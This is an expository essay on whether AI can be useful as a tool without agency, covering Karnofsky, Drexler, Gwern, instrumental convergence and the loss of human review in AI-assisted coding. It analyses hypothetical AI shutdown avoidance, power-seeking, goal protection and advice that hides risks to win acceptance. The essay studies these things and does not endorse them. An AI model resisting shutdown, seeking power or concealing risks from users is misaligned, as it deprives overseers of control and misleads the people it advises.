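# Useful AI without agency, and harm from simulated agency

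## What tools, agents and simulated agents are

A tool AI computes answers or options and shows them to a person, who decides what to do. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. A route planner that lists three ways to the airport is a tool, and a driverless taxi that takes one of them is an agent. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in 2012 while arguing about how to build advanced AI safely. The engineer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have since made their own arguments that AI can do much of what people want without pursuing goals. The essayist Gwern Branwen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disputed this.

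Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicated the dispute. A common view is that a language model has no goals and merely continues a document. Even on that view, it can write as a character who has goals, and ordinary software can turn what the character writes into actions. This leaves open whether an AI system can be highly useful without pursuing goals of its own, and whether a system that only simulates an agent can still pursue goals with serious consequences.

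An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other. A tool might be useful and harmless. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a plausible example. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton note in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) that people don't usually count it as an agent, since it only predicts. A tool might also be useful and harmful, as when a system that answers chemistry questions well helps a poisoner. Or it might be useful only once somebody makes it into an agent, as with a trading model that is valuable only because it places orders faster than a person could approve them. Whichever of these is true, the question about simulation remains open. Someone could think that tools suffice for nearly everything and still distrust language models as tools, because an agent-like character may appear in their answers. Someone else could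 expect agents to drive tools out of the market and still consider simulated agents harmless.

### Language models, post-training and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until it reaches a stopping point. In the first stage of training, developers show the network a vast body of human writing and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next in that writing. This stage measures only how well the network predicts existing text, not what a reader might do with its output.

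In post-training it can. Developers usually start with worked examples of good answers (instruction tuning), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or an automatic test scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The formula above still describes what the network computes, but the probabilities now lean towards whatever scored well and no longer estimate what a human author would have written next. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) hold that a model of human text is not goal-directed, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it goal-directed. Chai and Railton, in a version of their paper from July 2026, still describe most current AI systems as "essentially token-prediction machines". Both descriptions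 can be right, because a model can produce its output by predicting tokens whether or not training selected those outputs for their results.

A scaffold is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, feeds back results and turns its text into actions. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) includes one for a model that plays DiscoveryWorld, a two-dimensional game about doing science. The prompt describes the model as an agent in the game and requires exactly one action per turn, in a rigid text format that a program can parse. It also has an instruction to change strategy if the last action failed. The reply has one field each for a short thought, an action (such as moving north or teleporting to an object) and a prediction of what will follow, plus two for the action's arguments. The model produces only text, and the scaffold's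 code carries out the action in the game and puts the new observation into the next prompt.

*Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, puts the arrangement into symbols. An agent there is a language model together with its context and its tools, and it draws each action from

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid G, T, C_{t-1})$$

where $G$ is the goal, $T$ the available tools and $C_{t-1}$ the context just before step $t$. This has the same shape as the next-token formula: a conditional distribution, sampled again and again. The differences are that a goal now sits among the conditions and that the results of each action flow into the context for the next one.

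### Four accounts of agency

Whether a looped model of this kind is an agent depends on the account of agency, and at least four are in use.

The broadest definition of an agent is in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This is a closed-loop account because the agent's actions change what its sensors pick up next.

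On a stricter account, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for what to do in each situation) if their actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

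Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap. Given a chance to learn this, a mouse that was heading right to get the cheese will start heading left, while one that turns right out of habit will keep turning right. The two behave the same in the original set-up, so one needs to intervene to tell them apart. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the related point that outside constraints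 can stop a system from doing what it otherwise could, so behaviour in one environment may hide agency as well as falsely suggest it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a third account, the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent. The last is the intentional stance, which means working out what the thing ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett considers any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and in many cases, a believer in the fullest sense. For example, he explains why a chess computer won't take your knight by saying that it knows the capture would lose a rook and doesn't want that.

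They also include lightning, which suggests that the category is too broad. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" to narrow it. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups behaviours that physiology would not group together. If one simple mechanism explains everything a system does, describing the system as having beliefs and desires adds nothing.

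The most demanding account reserves agency for systems that act for themselves, with interests of their own. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets three conditions: the system must be an individual that its own activity produces and sustains, it must generate its own norms or goals, and it must be the origin and sustained source of its interactions with the environment. These conditions don't require intelligence. A bacterium plausibly meets them, because it keeps itself going and things can go badly for it. The paper finds that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) explains that they fail the condition on norms because the loss function, the score that training minimises and that gives the model its structure, comes entirely from outside the model's own operations. Philosophers of action have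 often required instead that things be "up to" the agent. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects that such definitions are modelled on human beings and so exclude most animals as well as machines.

Many social scientists reject the premise behind all of these, that agency is a property a thing has. Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that it is a status people attribute to one another and sometimes to machines, and that this attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They add that talk of ever more "agentic" models suits companies that may later want to shift blame onto their products. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in computer science in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so, and an observer has to supply some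 further principle to call that goal meaningless.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it matters less for the questions about usefulness and harm. Two observers who draw the boundary of a thermostat differently may disagree about whether it is an agent and still agree about what will happen to the room when somebody rewires the heater.

### Four systems compared

The accounts classify even ordinary cases differently. Several of the entries below come from applying a definition to a case, and some are arguable.

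| | Closed loop | Chooses outputs for their effects | Intentional stance | Acts for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Not alone; yes together with its designers | Barely | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, during a game | Yes if it searches through moves; generally no if a fixed network proposes them | Yes | No |
| Language model answering one question | No, on a strict reading | Depends on its training | Yes, but for a character | No |
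| The same model in a loop | Yes | Largely yes, within a task | Yes | No |

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The learned policy is frozen once training ends and generally won't adapt, so they consider the training process as a whole to be the agent.

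Chess engines differ in this way. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a neural network that proposes a move instantly from a program that searches explicitly through a tree of possible moves. Suppose the rules change so that the checkmated player wins. A search program given the new rules will start looking for ways to get itself mated, whereas the fixed network will keep playing its old, now losing, moves until someone retrains it. The two might have been equally strong before the change. The intentional stance works on both, since it helps an opponent to assume that either one wants to win.

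A language model that answers a single question is the hardest of the four to classify. It receives no feedback after answering, so there is no closed loop unless the answer counts as an action on the reader. If the model is told that the heater now cools, its advice on warming the room will change, but this shows only that it takes account of what heaters do. The test is to change the effect of its answers, for example by having users do the opposite of whatever it advises, and see whether the advice flips. After training on text prediction alone, there is no obvious reason why it should, except that the model might write what some author in that position might have written. Post-training complicates this because it selects outputs for an effect, a high score from a person or a test. If the raters had preferred rudeness, the model would be rude. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the model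 together with its post-training therefore looks much more like an agent than the model together with its first stage of training.

Nobody can predict a model's answer from its weights by hand, but with the intentional stance, anyone can predict it fairly well by asking what a helpful and well-informed assistant would say. If the prompt asks for a letter from a swindler, we have to base the prediction on a swindler's desires instead, even though the weights are the same.

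Most of the doubts about whether a language model is an agent shrink when the model runs in a loop. In DiscoveryWorld, the report of a failed action arrives as text on the next turn, and the model can try something else. It adapts within a single run with its weights frozen, because new text in its context changes what it does, partly replacing the retraining a chess network would need. (Abel and colleagues would reply, correctly, that this can still be described as a fixed function from histories to outputs, which is their point about frames.) The philosopher Christian Tarsney draws the same contrast in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Language models on their own "aren't particularly agentic", Tarsney writes, but they can be part of larger systems that are, in which a user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries it out with updates from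 the environment.

The loop brings the model only slightly closer to being an agent on the demanding account. The model now initiates more of its interactions with the world, which might help it meet the condition it only partly failed. But the user still sets the objective, and nothing goes badly for the model if the task fails.

### Simulated agency

A system simulates agency when it behaves like an agent pursuing goals but supposedly has no goals of its own. The standard example is a language model run in a loop. The looped system senses and acts, it changes course when its actions fail, and people can predict what it will do next by attributing beliefs and desires to it. By Barandiaran and Almendros's standard, the model inside the loop is still a "library-that-talks".

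A chess engine has a similar row in the table, but people don't usually describe it as simulating an agent. Its goal is to win, whoever the opponent is. With a language model, the goal that best predicts the behaviour may come from the text, so a new prompt can have the same weights negotiating for the other side. The goal belongs first to a character, which some researchers call a simulacrum to distinguish it from the model that generates it, the simulator.

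However, "no goals of its own" combines two claims. The first is that the model has no interests, so nothing matters to it in the way that food matters to an animal. The second is that no stable preference steers its outputs from one prompt to the next. The first could be true and the second false, because a post-trained model may favour certain outcomes in every character it plays without being able to fare well or badly. An argument for the first claim therefore doesn't establish the second, which is the one to check when predicting what the system will do.

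### The parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take, such as sending text, running code or moving money. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that simply learns to match its data has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers gave one class double weight. Chai and Railton use seven graded capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and also decline to rank agents on a single scale.

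Bengio and colleagues then claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers of an AI beyond human control, so eliminating any one of them would mitigate most of that risk. They also make the stronger claim that removing one property eliminates agency altogether.

The stronger version is close to true by definition, because Bengio and colleagues call a system agentic only if it has all three pillars. It also fits ordinary judgement poorly, since their example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who presumably still wants things. The weaker version is a substantive claim about risk, but it depends on eliminating a pillar entirely. If each pillar comes in degrees, a designer can usually only reduce it, which leaves open how much safety a partial reduction provides. Bengio and colleagues seem aware of this, as their own design restricts two pillars and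 they give redundancy as the reason.

Another difficulty is that an agent's components can be spread across a system. As they acknowledge, a user could repeatedly ask a non-agentic predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have scaffold code carry out the answers. The predictor would supply the intelligence, the user the goal, and the code the affordances, so the system would be goal-directed even though the model was not.

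### Instrumental convergence

A thermostat has a target and a switch, but the worry about agency concerns systems with a great deal of all three parts. The usual basis for this worry is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent similar subgoals. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch coffee if it stops working, so even this modest goal gives it a reason to stay in operation. Tarsney lists other candidate subgoals: gaining resources, gaining information, improving cognition, keeping options open, and protecting present goals from alteration. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, will presumably make fewer of them if that goal is changed.

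The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things from the premise that those things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that this is an inference from what would help agents to what they will pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to do.

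Tarsney is more sympathetic, and finds some truth in the thesis that power is a convergent subgoal. He models ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and calls a subgoal convergent if an agent with such goals would more likely than not pursue it. But he also proves that without knowing something about the agent's final goals, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power, in which case the thesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent's subgoals also depend on how broad its goal is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that survival is useful to the coffee robot only until the coffee arrives, while broader goals lead to subgoals on much larger scales and over much longer times.

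This reasoning requires a system to select actions for their effects, but not to have interests of its own. A language model run in a loop can do a fair amount of this on behalf of a character. If the character's goal is to finish a task and a shutdown would prevent that, avoiding the shutdown serves the goal, whatever one concludes about the underlying model. That doesn't settle whether the system would resist the shutdown, which is the gap Thorstad describes. The answer may depend a good deal on the character, because human writing includes many people who would give up a goal rather than do something wrong to achieve it, and many who would not.

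## The case that AI can be highly useful without agency

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky's argument came out of a disagreement with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who put the probability of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was working on "friendly" AI, roughly an agent whose goals would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky asked why anyone would need such an agent. If a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the results and do nothing else. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, made this one of his objections to the institute's work. The argument, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, goes roughly as follows:

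1. Nearly all existing software, including software with some AI in it, can run as a tool.
2. Intelligence probably involves considering several actions and scoring each of them before carrying any out.
3. If a program does this in separate steps, its programmers can leave out the instruction to carry out the best action and have the program display its results instead.
4. A general AI (one that can handle more or less any intellectual task) would be extraordinarily useful even if it only displayed results, and it would have no reason to mislead the people reading them.
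5. So general AI can probably take the form of a tool, which would be far safer than an agent.

In the emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote the calculation out as a short program. In symbols, it finds

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(f(a, D))$$

where $A$ is a fixed list of possible actions, $D$ is a fixed body of data, $f$ predicts the outcome of an action, and $U$ scores that outcome by what the user asked for. A tool and an agent can share this step. The tool's next instruction is to display $a^*$ along with its likely consequences and the best alternatives. The agent's next instruction is to carry out $a^*$.

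Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. Suppose the motorway to the airport takes 32 minutes, the ring road 35, and the road through town 44. $A$ is the set of three routes, $D$ is the map and current traffic, $f$ predicts the journey time, and $U$ gives shorter journeys higher scores. The tool lists all three routes with the motorway at the top. The driver then remembers that she has to collect a friend who lives off the ring road, so she adds a stop and the tool puts the ring road first. An agent version using the original scores would have set off down the motorway. The tool is useful here partly because the driver knows something that isn't in $D$.

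Karnofsky says that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise, although his own program contains a utility function. That function scores the predicted effects of *driving* each route, not the effects of *displaying* it. If drivers began doing the opposite of whatever appeared on the screen, the program would go on displaying the same route, so it does not choose its outputs for their effects. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, suggests that Google Maps could still be said to have a goal, which is to arrange the pixels so that they represent the shortest route. That seems right but harmless, since the goal concerns almost nothing else in the world.

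The first premise was a fair description of software in 2012. Even Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its candidate answers with their scores. The premise is weaker evidence about general AI now that developers sell language models that edit files and run code by themselves. Karnofsky offered the second premise as an intuition and said he wasn't highly confident in it.

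### Separating the calculation from the execution

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Tallinn worried mainly about the prediction function, $f$, where he thought all the potential problems were hidden. For instance, a program powerful enough to predict the world might take over other computers to answer a very hard question. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and that $f$ could be a formula that does the same on better hardware. He expected programmers to understand human prediction well enough to write it down, because learning general intelligence by trial and error seemed to require a perfect simulation of the whole world.

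AI has mostly developed differently, since trained networks acquire abilities that nobody wrote down. The premise is therefore worth testing on a system that learned its own method of calculation.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the engine's usual tree search. The researchers trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's internal activity, to recover the best move two turns ahead. In positions where the network had found a single best line of play, the probe was right 92% of the time. Interfering with the activity on the squares involved in those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the move the network proposed. The network therefore seems to have learned to look ahead without being programmed to.

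People can still stop this system from acting, because the network only outputs a probability for each legal move and plays nothing until somebody connects it to a board. But Karnofsky's tool is also supposed to explain what its recommendation would lead to, and the network is much worse at that. The line of play it considered is hidden in its internal activity, and recovering even part of that line took a research project. *My summary (now with endorsement by Eliezer!)*, from the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2012 reply, makes a similar point about the winner of Netflix's million-dollar prize, a blend of 107 algorithms. So the premise holds if it means only that programmers can keep the system from acting, but not if it means that people will be able to inspect the calculation. Karnofsky needs both, because a user who can't see why a plan scored well is less likely to notice what is wrong with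 it.

It is harder to withhold execution when the calculation includes actions. A language model that researches a question by searching the web and running code has acted many times before it displays anything. Karnofsky considered a version of this problem. His tool takes the data $D$ as given, or has a small set of safe, pre-approved ways to collect more. Otherwise, it recommends what data to collect and lets people decide. They can relax this review one domain at a time, once they have seen that a given kind of request causes no trouble. This keeps calculation separate from execution, but the tool has to wait for a person whenever it needs to try something new. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will replace tools because of delays like this.

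Programmers can restore an execution step that they have removed. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master program" that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably, though not definitely, turn the tool into a powerful agent. He also agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, but thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. The safety of separating out the execution step therefore depends on what the people who control the code choose to do. Tallinn put the probability below 10%, and perhaps below 1%, that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind of AI.

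### Drexler's AI services

Karnofsky had in mind one very capable program. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests that general capability might instead come from many programs, each providing a bounded service such as translating a document or designing a circuit. He calls this comprehensive AI services. No program needs to be able to do everything, and none holds long-term goals.

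If AI gradually makes it possible to automate every human task, it will also gradually automate AI research and development, which consists of human tasks such as proposing a network design, running tests and fixing faults. AI services will then include one that develops new services. If someone needs a task done that no existing service covers, the development service builds one that does. Drexler (2019) concludes in a set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*: "Automated service development is general intelligence".

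On this view, AI could improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself. Developers would use today's services to build better ones, just as engineers use existing chips to design new chips. People could set objectives and watch for problems from outside the research loop without slowing it, although Drexler expects them to be much more closely involved when the results go into products.

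Drexler's services include agents, such as software that drives a car to a destination the passenger picks, but he thinks people can do without agents that have broad, open-ended goals. His main example of a service that needs no such goals is translation. A superb translator would benefit from knowing psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is to turn one text into another, and it is done when the translation is finished. Gaining resources or surviving into next year wouldn't improve the translation. If training also penalises wasted computation, it will tend to discourage thinking about anything other than the translation.

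Drexler also fills a gap in Karnofsky's fourth premise, the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead. Whether this is true depends on what its developers optimise it for. Suppose a system recommends a plan $a$ in a message $m$, that the plan is worth $V(a)$ if the client follows it, and that rejected advice is worth nothing. A system optimised for results will maximise

$$P(\text{client accepts} \mid m) \times V(a)$$

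whereas Drexler's proposal is to maximise $V(a)$ alone, the value of the result *given* that the client accepts. Take a plan worth 10, which the client would accept with probability 0.3 after an honest description and 0.9 if the message left out the risks. On the results objective, honesty scores 3 and concealment scores 9. On Drexler's objective both score 10, so there is nothing to gain from concealing the risks. This works as far as the objective goes. But Drexler points out that if developers compete for users, the most appealing advisers may win even when their advice is bad, which brings back the pressure that the objective was supposed to remove.

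### Designing a drug as a chain of services

Drexler sketches a general architecture for engineering design and separately discusses biomedical research. Putting the two together, the development of a drug might go like this:

1. Researchers want a pill that slows scarring of the lungs. A conversational service discusses this with them and produces a technical specification: the drug should block a certain protein, spare the heart and liver, and survive digestion.
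2. A structure predictor calculates the protein's shape.
3. A generator proposes molecules, and other services predict how well each will bind to the protein, how toxic it will be and how hard it will be to make. This repeats until some candidates score well on everything.
4. A separately developed critic looks for reasons to reject those candidates.
5. Chemists, or robots working in one particular laboratory, make and test the few that remain. The results go into a shared library.
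6. Clinicians, regulators and patients decide whether to go ahead with trials. A service that predicts human disapproval draws their attention to the parts of the plan that people are most likely to object to.
7. If the candidates keep damaging the liver in ways that no service predicted, a development service uses the new results to build a better predictor.

Drexler uses this kind of breakdown to answer a standard worry, that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. None of the services above has the task of curing a disease. The generator's task is to find molecules with high scores, and kidnapping someone wouldn't raise a score. It may well find molecules that exploit a mistake in the toxicity predictor, but the laboratory tests might catch the problem.

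A process similar to part of this chain has already produced a drug that people have taken. Software from Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and generated a molecule to block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients and the trial mainly tested safety, so it's only tentative evidence that the drug works. But it shows that people can take a suggestion from software all the way to a clinical trial, with scientists deciding at every stage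 whether to continue.

### Whether the collection could become an agent

An obvious objection is that a group can pursue an open-ended goal even if each member has a limited task. A company can pursue profit for a century even though each employee has a limited job. A large enough collection of services might likewise pursue a goal that none of the individual services has.

Drexler replies that people have assumed this far too readily. Decision theorists have shown that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. This result covers a single agent, and there is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one function. Individually rational agents can even end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative. Services also differ structurally from a single agent, because a client can ask one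 service to criticise a rival's proposal. And if a service is a fixed function, always giving the same output for the same input, it can't negotiate with other services or adapt to their purposes.

These points show that a collection of services need not amount to an agent, but Drexler accepts that it might. He says that people could combine services into an agent on purpose, that competition could produce agents by accident (as evolution did), and that harmful interactions between services will probably be routine. He leaves the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour to further study.

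The feedback from use to development seems the part of Drexler's design most likely to cause trouble. A fixed translator can't adapt, but Drexler wants developers to upgrade services using experience from millions of users. Suppose developers upgrade a drug-design service according to how well its drugs sell. Over several rounds it will come to favour drugs that sell, whether or not they cure anyone, and if different drugs sold, it would favour those instead. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the service together with its upgrades then looks like an agent, even though each version is a fixed function. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light, and distinguishes them from an agent's will. The distinction matters to someone worried about a system that plans ways to evade its overseers, but perhaps less to someone worried about how the whole collection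 of services develops.

Drexler returned to the subject four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but found that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thinks this significantly weakens, but does not quite defeat, his earlier argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. General agents now look easier to build than he had thought, and he expects people to build them. He still knows of no persuasive argument that powerful, unitary agents would be more valuable than services.

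### What systems that do not act have achieved

The best-known success is protein-structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses the amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms to predict the position of each atom, and estimates how reliable its prediction is at each point in the chain. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in a blind competition on structures that experimenters had not yet made public. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind and its partners have since released more than 200 million predicted structures.

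AlphaFold, a tool without goals, solved a problem that had occupied biologists for decades: predicting the structures of proteins. It shows that such tools can be more than modest aids to science. But the problem suited this approach, because experimenters had already determined well over 100,000 structures for the network to learn from and can measure the accuracy of new predictions. Biologists still have to decide which proteins matter and what to do about them.

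Weather forecasting is a slightly different test because it requires predicting many steps into the future. GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, producing a ten-day forecast in 40 steps. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compares GraphCast, trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather, with the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures covering different variables, altitudes and lead times. It produced a forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. The European Centre began running its own machine-learned system alongside its physics-based model in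 February 2025.

A system can forecast a complicated world well in advance without trying to change it. GraphCast runs in a loop, but the loop only feeds its own predictions back into it, and its output doesn't affect the weather. This may make it too favorable an example for non-agentic tools. A forecast of a bank run or an election can change the outcome, and people want a lot of advice about such things.

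*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading in about 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

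With the AI system, they found 6.4 cancers per thousand women and did 44% fewer readings. Without it, they found 5.0 per thousand. The extra detections would be less impressive if most were cancers that would never have caused harm, so the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings also matters. In follow-up results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the same group reported 1.55 of these per thousand women with the AI system and 1.76 without. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI system was no worse.

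This is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because it measures what happened when doctors used the outputs. It also shows how a tool can gain a little authority. Radiologists made every diagnosis, but the system's score determined how many of them read each scan, and most of the saved labour came from no longer having two people read every one.

Each of these systems answers one kind of question and leaves time for a person to consider the answer. Drexler concedes that people will give AI direct control where speed is critical, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. He thinks people will keep control of strategy, where they have time to choose among options that AI proposes. Language models can answer a much wider range of questions than AlphaFold, and Bengio hopes to build a general predictor that does the same without acquiring goals. But many of the jobs people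 most want to hand over to AI, such as running a research programme, consist largely of deciding which question to ask next.

In the lung drug's development, people did the coordination. They judged which results to trust, chose what to make and test, and ran the trial. Drexler would say that coordination is one more service, with its own bounded task. But a service that took it over would have to keep track of the aim for months, notice when a step had failed and change the plan. Those abilities are a good part of what makes a language model in a loop look like an agent. The successes in proteins, weather and mammography are strong evidence that tools can do the individual steps, but they provide little evidence about whether a tool could coordinate them.

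## The case that agents will outperform and replace tools

The people who coordinated the work on the lung drug also set its pace, since nothing went ahead until they had decided what to do next. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that in situations like this, as AI gets faster, people who insist on approving every action will lose to competitors who don't. Gwern also thinks a system free to choose its own actions will become better at answering questions, so tools will fall behind even at the job their designers gave them.

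### Human approval as the bottleneck

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction $p$ of a job's time goes on one step, and that step becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a 100-minute job consists of 90 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human review. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 0.9 minutes and the job takes 10.9, which is about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the 10 minutes of review, so the job can never become more than 10 times faster.

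Dropping the review saves a larger share of the time as the machine gets faster. With the slow machine, it shortens the job from 100 minutes to 90, which is hardly worth the risk. With the fast machine, it shortens the job from 10.9 minutes to 0.9, so a competitor who drops the review can do 12 jobs in the time a firm that keeps it takes to do one. Gwern argues that a firm may then benefit from replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper.

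In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can make the firm at most twice as fast. The person may also stop adding much. When people first played chess with computers as partners, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, they mostly picked from moves that the machine suggested. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, the human partners' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

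Users also tend to want results rather than advice. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next, then switched to a system that used reinforcement learning to choose recommendations for their later effects. Gwern cites a 2019 talk in which the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state". This is a fairly clear case of an agent beating a predictor at a commercial task, although what it did better may not have been what viewers wanted.

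Amdahl's law assumes that every job needs the same amount of review and has to wait for it. A firm can often avoid this limit by reviewing only a sample of the jobs, or only the risky ones. It can also hire more reviewers to get through more jobs a day, but each job will still wait 10 minutes, which would be fine for a software company and useless for a trading firm. However, a faster machine usually gives the reviewer more to read.

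### What happened when AI began to write most of the code

Programming is a good test because programmers already review one another's work. They submit changes in batches called pull requests, which colleagues check before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

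Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI, although they are more confident that AI use raised the number than they are about how much. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

The company dealt with the shortage mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without writing anything. Late in the period, the company began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

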